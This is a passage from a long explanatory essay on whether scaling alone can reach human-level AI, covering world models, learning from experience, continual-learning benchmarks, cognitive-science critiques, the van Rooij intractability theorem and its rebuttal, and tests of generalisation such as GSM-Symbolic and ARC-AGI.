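With this method, an encoder that produced the same description for every scene would make the error zero but capture nothing. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, makes this much less likely by training E and P to match E′ without training E′ to match them. Instead, E′ is a copy that slowly follows E.

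For a robot, the predictor also needs the robot's next movement as input. In a 2025 paper, Meta reported training V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. A researcher sets the robot a task by giving it a picture of the desired result. The system encodes the picture, predicts the state that would follow from each of many possible movements, and picks the movements that should end closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, and the system repeats the process with a new camera image. With this method, robot arms moved objects that were new to the system.

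That is a good result for 62 hours of robot data, but the system also needed the million hours of video, which is more than ten times the waking life of a 16-year-old. Transformer notes that planning of this kind works only for fairly short, specific tasks so far. World models may also have to go through their own period of scaling. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, and some companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry because suitable video is scarce.

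Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates pixels, the approach LeCun rejects. Its scenes look realistic, but an agent can spend only a few minutes in them and can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is". This fits LeCun's criticism, but Google DeepMind has not had to start again with a different kind of model. Hassabis said in Y Combinator's *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough* (April 2026) that the company builds Genie on top of Gemini, its main LLM, which also handles images and sound.

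World models also go out of date. A robot can practise for millions of steps and then meet different lighting or an object lighter than expected. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that responds to such mismatches while planning, after training has ended.

### Learning by acting

Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research until 2026, object to the source of LLMs' training data. Text records what people have said, so an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, but an agent needs to predict what will happen, Sutton argued in the 2025 interview mentioned earlier. An agent that acts can find out when it is wrong. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn over months or years from one continuous stream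 of experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and heart rate and learn which advice helped.

The reinforcement learning that LLM developers already use is narrower, because it gives a pretrained model separate problems with checkable answers and ends before the model is released. When a model practises fixing software, for example, a program can test the repair within minutes, and the next problem doesn't depend on the last. An agent that runs a shop might cut prices in March and sell more, then lose money in June because customers have learned to wait for discounts. The agent has no answer key, its own decision has changed what it will see next, and it is hard to tell which decision caused the loss. People and animals cope with situations like this, but Transformer reports that models trained on checkable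 answers still struggle with them.

Silver wants to go further and use no human data. Investors have put more than $1 billion into his company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try this. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without studying any human games.

Yet board games suit self-play unusually well because their results are clear and easy to obtain, and DeepMind's next major game was harder. StarCraft II is a war game with far more possible actions and a partly hidden map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top human league in 2019, but only after first imitating 971,000 recorded human games. A program that starts with random moves in such a game may almost never find a good strategy by chance. This problem is worse outside games, where a model that has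 already learned what people usually do has a large advantage. AlphaZero could learn without solving this problem, but Silver's approach needs a way around it.

### Why an agent might never finish learning

Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) holds that the world is so much bigger than any agent that no agent can store the right response to everything. For example, a courier who works in a different city every month might have a navigation device with room for one detailed city map. If the device's contents can never change, the best map to store is a rough one of the whole country, which will be right about motorways and wrong about side streets. A device that loads a new map in each city does better with the same memory. Extra memory helps both devices, but the one that keeps updating does better as long as a detailed map of the whole country is too big to store.

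In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent is part of its world, so the world always contains more than the agent does. This challenges the view that a big enough model can hold everything that matters. They model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation and prove that capacity constrains an agent of any size. They measure the benefit of continued learning by comparing an agent's prediction errors with those of a copy that has stopped learning. In their experiment, deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes LLMs, struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

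The measure favours their conclusion because it rewards an agent for seeking out things it has yet to learn, so an agent that stops learning is bound to score badly. The proof doesn't show whether an accountant's or a programmer's work changes fast enough that such an agent would also do badly there, which is an empirical question.

Developers can't simply keep training a model after release, either. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so a training step that reduces error on new examples may undo what it learned from old ones. Researchers showed this in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents in professional work, lists several partial remedies, including replaying old examples and adding new weights for new tasks. Hassabis, who studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, points out that the brain replays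 important episodes during sleep. DeepMind borrowed the idea in 2013 for a program that learned Atari games.

### Can longer memory close the gap?

In April, Hassabis told Y Combinator that the odds were roughly even that one or two big ideas are missing. He was pretty sure that pretraining, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning would be part of the final system. He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and more consistent performance as unsolved, and he thinks human-level AI, which he expects around 2030, will need all of them. In January he had told Big Technology that existing techniques had plenty of headroom. In the version of that interview published by CMSWire, he also said that, if pushed, he would lean towards the need for new ideas, so his April estimate is slightly more favourable to existing methods.

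People who expect scaling to close these gaps have an encouraging precedent. In 2020 researchers found that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Nobody had designed a separate mechanism for this, which came from pretraining on a large scale. On this view, pretraining stands in for evolution and childhood, and the prompt is the driving lesson. Models may then already learn from little practice, and what they lack is a way to keep what they have learned. *Continual Learning Exam* writes the two ways of keeping it as

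(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

where θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that updates both. A developer can leave θ alone and improve s, by giving the model a longer context (the text it can take in at once) or better memory tools.

Hassabis finds this unsatisfying and calls storing everything in the context "pretty brute force". He estimates that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a month of 16-hour days would take about 1.4 billion tokens. Even with unlimited room, the system would have to find the one memory that matters for the decision at hand, and that search takes computation.

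Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much current systems gain from experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. Each system does the work twice, with its memory and without, and its score is

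gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

A system that earned 20 points out of 100 without memory and 40 with it would have a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context had the highest gain across six kinds of task, at 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. An elaborate memory system called ACE, the most expensive one tested, came tenth with 8.6%. Systems often kept an early wrong conclusion even when feedback contradicted it.

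These results offer some support for scaling, since the simplest method beat the specially designed ones, much as Sutton would predict. But the best system still missed about three quarters of the available improvement, partly because it had trouble revising what it had stored, which a longer context does not fix by itself. The models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

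*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tests newer models on more realistic work, with 120 tasks across 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* presents this as evidence that learning from experience is hard for current agents, but a system that learned nothing along the way could score about the same. If it had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would pass about 46% of the levels and finish about 24% of the tasks. The low scores may mostly reflect hard assignments. *Continual Learning Bench* is better evidence of a real gap in learning because it compares each system with itself.

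Every agent in the October test had frozen weights, so it could learn only through notes and saved skills. The test's creators suggest using the tasks to train models as well as test them. If reinforcement learning on such tasks taught a model to keep good notes and discard outdated ones, it would close much of this gap without a new learning method.

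## The case for understanding cognition first

Sutton wants researchers to stop building their own ideas of objects, space and other agents into machines. Many people who study children disagree, because infants seem to have some of these ideas within months of birth. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and two colleagues argue that people learn quickly because they build models of how the world works and reuse the parts. They want engineers to study those models and give machines something similar. Engineers would need to start from what psychologists already know, but they wouldn't need a finished theory of the mind.

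By about two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through each other. Before they can talk, they distinguish agents from objects and expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. According to Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Lake and colleagues think such abilities are what "any human-like learner must start with". They leave open how much of this knowledge comes from evolution and how much infants learn very early.

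They add three features of later learning. People make new concepts from old parts, so someone who knows about wheels, platforms and handlebars can make sense of a Segway after seeing one. People look for causes as well as patterns. They also learn how to learn, so their third board game takes less time to learn than their first.

Lake and colleagues illustrate the difference with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing network practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional player scored after two hours of practice. Later networks came close to the player's score or passed it, but only after hundreds of hours. A person who knows the game can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as finishing with exactly 1,000 points. The network had learned which moves raise the score, so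 it would have had to train again for the new goal. The criticism about switching goals applies less to current LLMs, which can take a new goal from a sentence.

### A concept that a child applies to a new case

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel found that young children can form concepts based on what objects cause to happen. They built a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks were on it, and told children that one of these blocks was a "blicket". When asked for another blicket, three- and four-year-olds often chose a block that had also set off the machine over one that merely looked like the first.

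In a 2004 experiment, Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum (one of Lake's co-authors) and Gopnik made the new case harder. Two blocks, A and B, set off the machine together. The experimenter then put A on the machine alone. The child had to say whether B was a blicket without seeing B tested alone.

Suppose the child thinks that a fraction p of all blocks are blickets, and that the machine goes off whenever at least one blicket is on it. After A and B set it off together, the probability that B is a blicket is

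p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1/(2 − p).

If one block in six is a blicket, this comes to about 55%. If A alone then fails to set off the machine, B must be a blicket. If A succeeds, it also explains the first result, so the probability that B is a blicket falls back to one in six, or 17%.

Four-year-olds answered in much this way. They nearly always called B a blicket when A had failed, and seldom when A had succeeded. A learner that only counted how often B appeared with the music would have given the same answer both times, because the count was the same. To get the right answer, a child needs some idea of how the machine works.

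An LLM can solve this puzzle when it is described in words, so causal reasoning doesn't have to be built in. But the child is only four years old, and Chinchilla was trained on roughly a trillion words of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 20,000 years to read that much. Lake and colleagues' case is therefore stronger as an argument about sample efficiency than as an argument that large networks can't acquire causal models at all.

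### Marcus's proposal to build in symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need help from explicit symbols. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, so that 0110 gave 0110. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When Marcus gave the network 1111, it tended to answer 1110. People who see the same examples usually assume the rule is to copy the number, and answer 1111.

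The network had a separate output unit for each digit. In training, the correct output for the last unit was always 0, so it learned to produce 0 whatever the input. Because each unit had its own weights, what the other three learned about copying did not transfer to it. A programmer would write the rule as f(x) = x, where x can stand for any number. Marcus believes that much of human thought uses variables like this. A person who learns that a sister's child is a niece or nephew can apply the rule to a family they have just met.

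In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposes neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. For example, a shop could use a neural network to extract the purchase and return dates from a customer's email, and a program to allow a refund if the dates were no more than 30 days apart. The network handles the many ways people write, and the program applies the same rule to every customer. Marcus would also build in basic knowledge, and his 2018 list included representations of objects and places, causality, and the difference between a kind of thing and a particular example of it.

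The refund system shows where this can go wrong. If a customer writes "I posted it last week but your courier lost it", someone has to decide whether the item counts as returned. The network may also extract the wrong date, and the program will then apply the rule correctly to a false fact. If the designers try to write rules for every such case, they face the same problem as the people who built medical programs in the 1970s.

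Later networks also learned to copy without explicit symbols. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so it can apply what it learns about copying a word in one place everywhere else. This counts against the claim that only symbols can provide a general rule, but it also gives Marcus some support, because the ability depends partly on a design that people chose, as it did with convolution. Many LLMs can now write a short program and run it to do a calculation, which makes them neurosymbolic in a loose sense. The current disagreement is over whether people need to design the symbolic part or a network can learn when to use one.

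### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. A developer can raise a system's skill at almost any task by giving it more practice, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, the formula is

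intelligence = average over tasks of [GD / (P + E)].

GD is generalisation difficulty, or how much the task differs from what the system has met before. P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and E for the experience it gained while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game with a difficulty of 10, and both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 3 units of experience and scores 10/(2 + 3), or 2. The other needs 98 and scores 10/(2 + 98), or 0.1. They play equally well, but by this measure the first is 20 times as intelligent at this task. Skill that a developer produces by adding training data therefore does little to raise the score.

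Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general procedure can find that length. Chollet therefore created a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, that require only basic knowledge of objects, numbers, shapes and goals.

Chollet's definition is often used alongside Lake's and Marcus's arguments, but it doesn't favour building knowledge in. P is in the denominator with E, so a designer who supplies the answer gains no more than one who supplies a million examples. Built-in knowledge raises the score only if it helps the system learn many things the designer didn't anticipate. Learning efficiently matters more when the task is new and few examples exist. A company that needs its accounts done may not care how much practice the system needed, and RAND's definition of AGI would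 count the work.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the way learners get their experience also matters. People are "active seekers of information, not passive predictors of next tokens," Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. They are curious, they intervene in the world to see what happens, and most care about the consequences of their actions. Mitchell attributes part of the gap between people and LLMs to this difference, and to LLMs' lack of bodies and motives of their own.

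Experiments with children support the point about curiosity. In 2007 Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers. When an adult and a child pressed both levers together and two toys popped up, the child couldn't tell which lever did what. These children were more likely to keep playing with the same box than children who had seen each lever work separately. They preferred the toy they could still learn something from. A model in pretraining can't choose what to learn from in this way, because it receives the next piece of text whether or not that text is informative.

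Building a curious system may not require a theory of the mind, however. A developer can reward an agent for discovering things it couldn't predict, and the agents that Silver and Sutton propose would choose their own actions. Caring is harder to define. If it means acting consistently to bring about some results and avoid others, reinforcement learning can produce it to some degree. If it means that the outcome matters to the system, researchers have no agreed way to test for it, and it's unclear which cognitive tasks a system would fail without it.

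### The claim that human-like AI is intractable to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that more data could not eventually make up for inefficient learning, a possibility the arguments so far leave open. They present a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable, and conclude that nobody will build human-level AI this way in the foreseeable future. By human-level AI they mean AI that can deal with open-ended situations as people do, using any relevant belief to solve a new problem.

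A problem is tractable here if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of size 60, a method that takes n² steps needs 3,600 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a billion billion. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in tractable time. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a tractable method.

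The argument starts with an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine and works under better conditions than any real engineer. The data have no errors or bias. Each item pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Dr Ingenia can collect more items at will and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The only restriction is that the finished program must fit within a given amount of memory, K.

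Van Rooij and colleagues call Dr Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. The source of the data is a probability distribution D. Situations are strings of n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 8 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 0.78% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program has to succeed only 0.79% of the time. The learning method may fail on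 most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible either.

Van Rooij and colleagues set this standard extremely low on purpose. They reason that if finding even a program that barely beats chance is intractable, finding one that behaves like a person must be at least as hard.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives a size limit k and examples that each consist of n binary digits and a label, 0 or 1. The computer is guaranteed that either some efficient program no longer than k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. It has to decide which is true.

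Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. The proof settled a question that had been open for three decades.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the n digits as a situation and the label as the correct behaviour, and set the memory limit K equal to k.
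2. Run the supposed learning method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.

If a perfect short program exists, the learning method will find a short program that beats chance in at least some runs. If no short program beats chance, the method can't find one. The test scores therefore show which case is true. Because a tractable method for AI-by-Learning could be used to solve an NP-hard problem tractably, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no tractable method for AI-by-Learning exists.

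They conclude that every existing AI system must differ greatly from people, even if it appears human-like, because it came from a process that finished in a reasonable time and so can't have solved the intractable problem. They call such systems "decoys". In their view, these systems are bound to have failures that casual use misses, which is why careful tests keep exposing them. They apply the same conclusion to substantial parts of cognition, such as language or reasoning, because if engineers could tractably build each part and put the parts together, they would have a tractable way to build the whole.

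The conclusion, if correct, would also rule out much of what Marcus and Lake want to build, because Dr Ingenia may use any method, including training a neurosymbolic system on human data.

### Whether the theorem applies to human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that some learning problem is intractable but denies that Dr Ingenia faces that problem. The task description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that an efficient process could generate, because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance may have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows that no tractable method can learn from every such distribution, but a method could fail on many of them and still succeed on human behaviour.

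To make the problem obvious, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, the collection of photographs that researchers used to test AlexNet. The mathematics stays the same, so the same reasoning would make ImageNet intractable to learn, yet networks learned it. The reasoning would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, a task that a beginner could write a program to learn.

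Someone could make the same mistake about SAT, a standard problem in logic. A computer gets a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false or z is true" and has to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. SAT is NP-hard, but if every condition mentions at most two variables, a fast method exists. Guerzhoy points out that showing a particular SAT problem is difficult requires looking at its structure, because it isn't enough that SAT is hard in general.

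Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow grammar, and the pictures people see contain edges, surfaces and objects. Learners have structure too, including what machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others. No bias is better than another when averaged over every conceivable problem, but some biases suit the problems that actually occur, as convolution suits photographs.

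Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real task is at least as hard as the idealised one they set Dr Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that perfect data and a low standard make the idealised task easier, but having to cope with arbitrary data makes it harder, so the real task could be easier overall.

Hirahara's paper contains another reason to doubt that the hard cases resemble human behaviour. When a perfect short program exists in these cases, it uses a simple kind of rule, in which the label is 1 if an odd number of certain input digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three examples, 100 with label 1, 010 with label 0 and 001 with label 1, show that the first and third digits count, so the label for 101 must be 0. Hirahara notes that it is easy to find a rule that fits the data, using the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations. It is hard to find out whether a much shorter program would do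 the same job.

A program needs about n bits to record which of n digits count. If the memory limit, K, left room for that, a computer could solve the equations and test the resulting rule on new examples to see whether it had a perfect program. These cases can therefore be hard only when K is so small that the whole program must be at most about as long as the description of a single situation. An LLM with hundreds of billions of weights is far larger than any text a user gives it, and its developers don't need to find the smallest network that works. Some data may be hard to learn even for large programs, and much of cryptography depends on this. But Hirahara explains that the known proofs of this difficulty rest on cryptographic assumptions, and that nobody has shown the problem to be NP-hard.

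### Attempts to repair the argument and the authors' replies

Supporters of the theorem could try to show that human behaviour includes data that no one can learn to predict. A person with pen and paper can follow almost any procedure, including one that scrambles a message so well that nobody can work backwards from the result. Guerzhoy finds this argument inconclusive. If the data include the person's written steps, a learner can copy them one at a time. If the training data include a computer program for the procedure, the learner may be able to use it. Without the steps or the key, a machine may be unable to predict the output, but other people couldn't predict it either, so this failure wouldn't make the machine less human-like.

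According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has replied that the proof uses only data that an efficient process could produce, not arbitrary data. This restriction removes some irrelevant cases, since human thought is presumably an efficient process. But it still allows many distributions that have nothing to do with people, including the output of scrambling procedures, and the proof needs only one family of hard cases.

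Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, restate the original conclusion and add that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. In the main text, they treat the 2024 result as established and don't discuss the objection about arbitrary data. The rebuttal also appeared in 2026, in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

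The objection defeats the claimed proof that human-level AI is intractable. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it includes the hard cases, and no one has done either. Guerzhoy adds that the rebuttal doesn't prove the opposite, so human behaviour might still be intractable to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable.

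Each of the main camps can also find some support in the reply about structure. A supporter of scaling can argue that large networks happen to have suitable biases, since they already learn so much. Lake and Marcus can argue that children show which biases are needed. A child learns to behave like the people around it within a few years, so a learner that starts with a human brain can learn human behaviour.

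### The complexity assumption behind the theorem

An NP-hardness proof shows that a problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. It rules out a tractable method only if some problem in NP has no tractable method, an assumption no one has proved. Because Hirahara's proof and the learning method in AI-by-Learning both use random choices, the assumption has to cover methods that use randomness and occasionally make mistakes. Computer scientists write this assumption as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that such methods can solve in tractable time. NP ⊄ BPP implies the better-known assumption P ≠ NP, which covers only methods without randomness.

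The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It says that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each condition, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Whether P = NP is still open, and the theorem about AI-by-Learning doesn't need the stronger assumption. Hirahara proves NP-hardness without using the hypothesis, and a method can be faster than exponential and still be intractable. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, because √n eventually outgrows any multiple of log n.

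But an NP-hard problem isn't necessarily astronomically hard, and without the hypothesis there is less reason to expect the number of steps to grow exponentially. At n = 400, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps could never finish, while one that takes 2^√n steps needs only about a million. At n = 10,000, the second method would need about 10³⁰ steps, which is also out of reach. NP-hardness alone doesn't determine which growth rate applies or at what size the problem becomes impractical. Van Rooij and colleagues need to know both to predict what engineers can do in the next few decades.

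In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) questions whether sceptics are entitled to assume P ≠ NP here. Evolution, a physical process, produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable whenever P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept that something so unlikely happened.

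The argument from evolution is a good reply to anyone who says that creating a human-level mind is intractable by any route. It is weaker against the theorem itself, which is about learning to imitate people from examples of their behaviour. Evolution had no people to imitate, and any mind that could survive was good enough. So we can accept the argument, keep assuming that P ≠ NP, and still think imitation might be intractable.

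### Using computation to study the mind

Van Rooij and colleagues object to "makeism", their name for the belief that people can build cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. They still want cognitive scientists to use computation, but for testing theories of the mind, as AI researchers often did in the field's early decades.

Researchers can learn about the mind without building one. A psychologist might propose, for example, that people settle on whichever set of beliefs fits together best. Someone who can accept or reject each of 60 beliefs has 2⁶⁰ possible sets to choose from, about a billion billion. If mathematicians can show that no shortcut finds the best set, brains can't be finding it either, and the psychologist has to change the theory. Perhaps people accept a good enough set, or their beliefs form small groups that they can sort out separately. Each version leads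 to different predictions.

The method is slow, and van Rooij and colleagues think nothing faster will work. Their case for it doesn't depend on the disputed theorem. Even if engineers can build a human-level machine, psychologists will still want to know how people think, and a machine with the same abilities may not provide the answer. For example, a computer can sort a list by many different procedures, and someone who sees only the result can't tell which one it used.

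### Building before explaining

Engineers have often built things that scientists could not yet explain. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines only in 1824, when he still thought heat was a kind of fluid. Physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, when steam engines had been in use for well over a century. Engineers could likewise build human-level AI first and let scientists explain it later, perhaps by studying the machine.

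Before Newcomen built his engine, experimenters had shown that the atmosphere presses on a piston with a vacuum beneath it, and his engine used this pressure. Developers of LLMs are in a similar position, since they know how gradient descent adjusts weights but can't fully explain why the resulting models generalise so well.

Theory also proved valuable once it arrived. Carnot's work led to a formula for the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work, 1 − T_c/T_h, where T_h is the temperature of the heat source and T_c that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and surroundings at 30°C, the limit is about 19%. At 200°C it rises to about 36%. Engineers now knew how much they could improve their engines and that hotter steam was one way to do it. AI developers have nothing comparable for intelligence, because scaling laws set no such limit on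 what a better method could do.

The steam engine shows that people can build a useful machine before they understand the principles behind it, but not that such a machine would think as people do. Newcomen's engine replaced horses for pumping water, but nobody learned from it how muscles work. Van Rooij and Guest compare AI models to tide tables, according to Radboud University, where they work. People could predict high and low water from these tables long before anyone knew what caused the tides. A model could likewise predict accurately what people will say without explaining why they say it.

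A tide table may be enough for a sailor, but a harbour authority that deepens the channel can change the tides, and it can't work out the new ones from the old table. Employers face a similar problem with machines whose minds, if they have them, work differently from ours. An employer who hires someone able to do advanced mathematics can assume that person can also do simple sums. The Yale Review essay warns against assuming this about current AI, whose abilities are much more uneven, so users have to test it to find out where it will fail.

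## Tests of whether scaled models generalise

A model generalises if it does well on cases that differ from those in its training. A model that only recalls repeats an answer it has already seen, or reuses a method that works for one familiar type of question. Both models give the right answer to a familiar question, so a tester can tell them apart only with questions on which recall would fail.

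Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't show whether a model generalises, because some of their questions may be in its training data, a problem called contamination. In The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. To prevent contamination, Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions and an independent audit. This keeps exact copies out of the training data, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar questions.

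Private questions don't necessarily expose shortcuts either. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training pictures of malignant lesions. New photographs by the same doctors would have contained the same clue. To find the shortcut, a researcher has to change the clue without changing the lesion, for example by covering the ruler.

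Exams designed for people are also hard to interpret when an LLM takes them. A bar exam tests only a small part of what lawyers do, and examiners assume that people who pass can also do related work. They also assume that candidates haven't memorised thousands of books. Neither assumption is safe for an LLM, so GPT-4's comfortable pass was weaker evidence that it could practise law than the same score would be for a graduate.

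### Irrelevant facts in school arithmetic

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple altered familiar questions to see whether models were relying on shortcuts. They took problems from a popular benchmark of school arithmetic and added facts that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

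Every model in the study did worse on the altered problems. The worst affected lost about 65 percentage points, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 17.5. Those models are long out of date, but later ones have made the same kind of mistake. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% on Bangla school problems after researchers added two irrelevant facts. In *DAGGER* (2026), small reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on Bangla problems, while one small model without reasoning training fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most harmful additions were quantities that belonged to another person or thing in the story.

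*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026) helps to explain the error. It rebuilt Apple's test and added two kinds of filler sentence for comparison. Filler without a number made no measurable difference, so the extra length wasn't the problem. Filler with a number lowered scores by 5 to 7 points, and a misleading fact like the one about the kiwis lowered them by about 10. The models seem to have learned that every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, which is nearly always true in textbooks.

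Children learn this shortcut too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an answer from the two numbers. The kiwi error therefore shows that a model relied on a shortcut, but not that it cannot reason. To compare models with people, researchers would need to give both the same altered problems.

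Supporters of scaling expect these errors to fade as models improve, and the smaller losses of reasoning models are consistent with that. But more reasoning doesn't always help. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models with extra training in reasoning mentioned distracting objects in pictures more often than the models they were built from, especially when they answered incorrectly. Once a model had used an irrelevant object as evidence, further reasoning could make the mistake worse.

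The obvious next test is to give Apple's problems to the strongest models of late 2026. If their scores fell by 10 points, it would be hard to argue that larger models learn the structure of a problem. If their scores fell no more than those of educated adults, Sutskever could no longer use this kind of error as evidence that models generalise much worse than people. Marcus's argument would also be weaker, because a neural network would have learned to apply the rule reliably without anyone building it in.

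### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet designed his puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, so that recall would help as little as possible. The solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. A rule might be that every shape falls until it hits something, or that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest. No two puzzles share a rule. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, leaves out puzzles that a program can solve by brute force, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules.

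Most people can solve most, but not all, of the puzzles. LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the first version of ARC-AGI, and on average they solved 64% of the puzzles in its public evaluation set. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, puts the average for ARC-AGI-2 at about 60%. In November 2026, the leading models scored 98.5% on the first version and 92% to 96% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

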